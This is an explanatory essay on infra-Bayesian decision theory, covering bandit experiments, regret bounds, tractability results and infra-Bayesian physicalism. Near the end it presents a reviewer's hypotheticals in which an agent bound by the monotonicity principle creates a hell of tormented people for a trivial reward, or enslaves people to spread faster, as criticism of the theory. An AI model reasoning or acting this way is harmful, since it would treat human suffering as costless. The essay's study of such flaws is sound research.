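Aryal and colleagues measured how much reward an agent loses by being cautious in a *bandit* problem, in which it repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, and sees only the result of the one it picks. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the other with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the agent also occasionally loses 1,000 when it picks the 0.7 arm. Their infra-Bayesian program had ordinary probabilities for which arm was the 0.7 arm, but Knightian uncertainty about whether the world was risky.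 They compared it with Bayesian programs that always chose the arm with the higher expected reward.

| True share of risky worlds | Program | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **99%** | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| **99%** | Bayesian that expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| **99%** | Bayesian that expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| **1%** | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| **1%** | Bayesian that expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

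The infra-Bayesian program did much better than a Bayesian program with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about a hundred times that of the Bayesian program. The experiment supports caution when a catastrophe is possible and the agent has little idea how likely it is. It doesn't show how often real agents have priors as wrong as the bad one tested here.

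### How detailed must the hypotheses be?

A mathematician who spent three months studying infra-Bayesianism with Kosoy as mentor later wrote a mostly critical review. The reviewer thought the theory handled Newcomblike problems well and considered its failure on the full-box version minor and fixable with a little randomness. The main complaint was that the theory had many definitions and conjectures but very few proofs that infra-Bayesian agents have some good property AIXI lacks. This didn't surprise the reviewer, since only about two people had worked on the theory, and only for a few years.

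The theory also does nothing about *traps*, which are irreversibly harmful acts that an agent can learn about only by trying them. An agent that is too afraid of traps never experiments, and one that isn't afraid enough may soon destroy itself. The reviewer considered this the most serious flaw in AIXI as a model of a real agent, and thought solving it would need a separate theory.

The reviewer also questioned the central idea that an agent can manage with incomplete hypotheses. If a hypothesis leaves too much open, its worst-case guarantee may be worthless. The reviewer suspected that useful hypotheses would still need more detail than any real agent could handle, in which case neither Bayesian nor infra-Bayesian reasoning would be fully feasible.

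*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, an introductory series, describes a partial answer. An agent can merge many detailed states of the world into a few broad ones and use credal sets for the transitions between them. It can then ignore the details and still have a guarantee about its performance in the full environment. Whether that guarantee is high enough to be useful depends on the environment, and it may not be if the Predictor responds to fine details of the agent's reasoning.

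### What can the agent provably learn?

Since the review, Kosoy and others have proved several results about regret. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, introduced a version of the bandit problem in which each arm has a fixed credal set instead of a fixed probability distribution. The agent doesn't know these sets, but it knows a class of hypotheses about them that includes the true one. In each round, the agent picks an arm, and an adversary picks any distribution from that arm's set. The value of an arm is its lowest expected reward, and V* is the value of the best arm under the true hypothesis. After T rounds, the agent's regret is:

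T × V* − expected total reward

This standard compares the agent with someone who knows the true hypothesis but not what the adversary will do. An agent has no regret if it earns V* per round, even if the adversary was lenient and another arm would have given a higher reward.

In another experiment by Aryal and colleagues, one arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and these probabilities may change every round. The infra-Bayesian program always chooses the second arm, which guarantees an average of 0.4. If the probabilities are actually 0.7 and 0.4 in every round, the program earns an average of 0.3 less per round than it would from the first arm. It never switches, because the adversary could lower the first arm's probability as soon as it did. Its regret relative to the best arm in the real environment grows in proportion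 to T, but it has no regret by Kosoy's standard.

For a large class of these problems, Kosoy's 2024 algorithm keeps regret over T rounds roughly proportional to √T. The average regret per round shrinks as 1/√T, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds. Appel and Kosoy extended the theory in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) to other kinds of decisions, including reinforcement learning with a limited number of states. They measure how much regret an agent might incur under hypotheses that its observations can barely distinguish from its current estimate. Hypotheses that are easier to distinguish count less.

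These results concerned how much experience an agent needs and didn't show that a computer could do the necessary calculations in a reasonable time. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) found a special case where a computer can. Each arm is a point in one ball and each outcome is a point in another, and the balls can have any number of dimensions. The reward is a linear function of both, and each hypothesis consists of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy. Their algorithm achieves regret of about √T, and its running time grows polynomially rather than exponentially with the size of the problem.

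Kosoy and Pathak begin with a simpler algorithm that plays in blocks of n rounds:

1. It keeps an ellipsoid that represents the combinations of arms and average outcomes it has learned are possible.
2. It chooses the arm with the highest worst-case reward among those possibilities and plays it for the whole block.
3. If the average outcome falls outside the ellipsoid, it enlarges the ellipsoid to include it.

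Enlarging the ellipsoid increases its volume by at least a constant factor, so this can happen in only about log n blocks. Each of those blocks adds at most about n to the regret. In the other blocks, the agent was approximately right about the arm, and random noise adds about √n per block. The total is roughly n log n + T/√n, which is lowest, at about T^(2/3), when n is about T^(2/3). The better algorithm ends a block as soon as the outcomes differ enough from its predictions, which lowers the regret to about √T. They credit this improvement to an AI system, GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes.

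The agent may never learn the complete hypothesis. If the adversary uses only some of the distributions it could have chosen, the agent can't find out about the rest. This doesn't increase its regret, because a distribution that the adversary never uses doesn't harm the agent.

Small changes make the problem NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists for it unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This happens if the outcomes form a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions) instead of a ball, if the arms form a general polytope (a shape with flat faces), or if the equations in the hypotheses are slightly more complicated. In these cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the agent knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which finding the best arm is easy but learning is still hard.

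The infra-Bayesian researchers describe their work as a small step, and it is far from producing an agent that can learn to deal with any predictor. Counterfactual mugging needs a supra-POMDP. Kosoy wrote in an earlier discussion that nobody had yet proposed an algorithm with a good regret bound for these models, although she thought one very probably existed. An agent could treat every policy as an arm in a bandit problem and try them all, but she considers this blind trial and error because it ignores regularities in the world.

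### How embedded is the agent?

Kosoy points out that her argument for incomplete hypotheses would apply even if a clear boundary separated the agent from its environment. Infra-Bayesianism keeps that boundary. The agent receives observations through one fixed channel and acts through another, and no hypothesis describes a world that rewrites the agent's policy. Such an agent resembles AIXI, and Demski and Garrabrant's Alexei, more than Emmy. The theory mainly addresses the problem that the agent is smaller than its world, and does less to address the problem that the agent is made of the same material as that world.

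Kosoy's *infra-Bayesian physicalism* tries to remove the channels. Its hypotheses describe the universe from outside, including which computations the universe runs. The agent's own program is one of those computations. The agent doesn't know what every computation will output, so it also needs beliefs about mathematics and about how computations relate to physical events. Its utility depends on which computations the universe runs rather than on a stream of rewards.

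AIXI's hypotheses have to produce the agent's own observations. Even if the laws of physics are simple, the correct program must also specify where in the universe the agent is, which may take a very long description. AIXI therefore needs more evidence to learn the truth, and it tends to believe that it is somewhere easy to describe. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that this could lead AIXI to conclude that it lives in a special kind of simulation. His argument doesn't apply to a physicalist agent, which doesn't favour hypotheses that put it in an easily described place.

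Physicalism also helps when an agent's understanding of the world changes. An agent that values human beings might learn that everything consists of atoms and no longer know what its values refer to. If it instead values certain computations, it can keep the same values as it learns more about how the universe carries them out.

Kosoy says that a physicalist agent would also take one box in a straightforward repeated form of the full-box version. But it doesn't always choose as a UDT agent would. Suppose the agent presses button A or button B and then plays Newcomb's problem, and Omega fills the opaque box only if the agent would take one box after pressing either button. A UDT agent takes one box. A physicalist agent that meant to press A might regard the agent that pressed B as a different agent, and therefore as unpredictable, so it might take both boxes.

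The biggest drawback is the *monotonicity principle*, under which no computation can have negative value, so an agent can at worst treat suffering as worth nothing. The reviewer describes an agent that could create a hell, torment people for eons and get an ice cream in return. If the ice cream has any value, the agent accepts. Kosoy acknowledges that this is a serious problem. Her best reply so far is that the accessible universe is probably finite, so resources spent on a hell aren't available for something better. But this gives the agent a reason to avoid a hell only when it has a better use for the resources. The reviewer imagines it enslaving people because this would help it reach more of the universe sooner.

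The theory also assumes that value depends only on which computations happen. The reviewer notes that a physicalist agent wouldn't mind if the moments of a person's life were run on different computers, a thousand years apart. Someone could accept this about minds and still reject monotonicity, but the reviewer saw no way to remove monotonicity without rebuilding the theory. The reviewer regards infra-Bayesian physicalism as a failed framework. Kosoy accepts that the objections may be right, but thinks working out the mathematics is the best way to find out.
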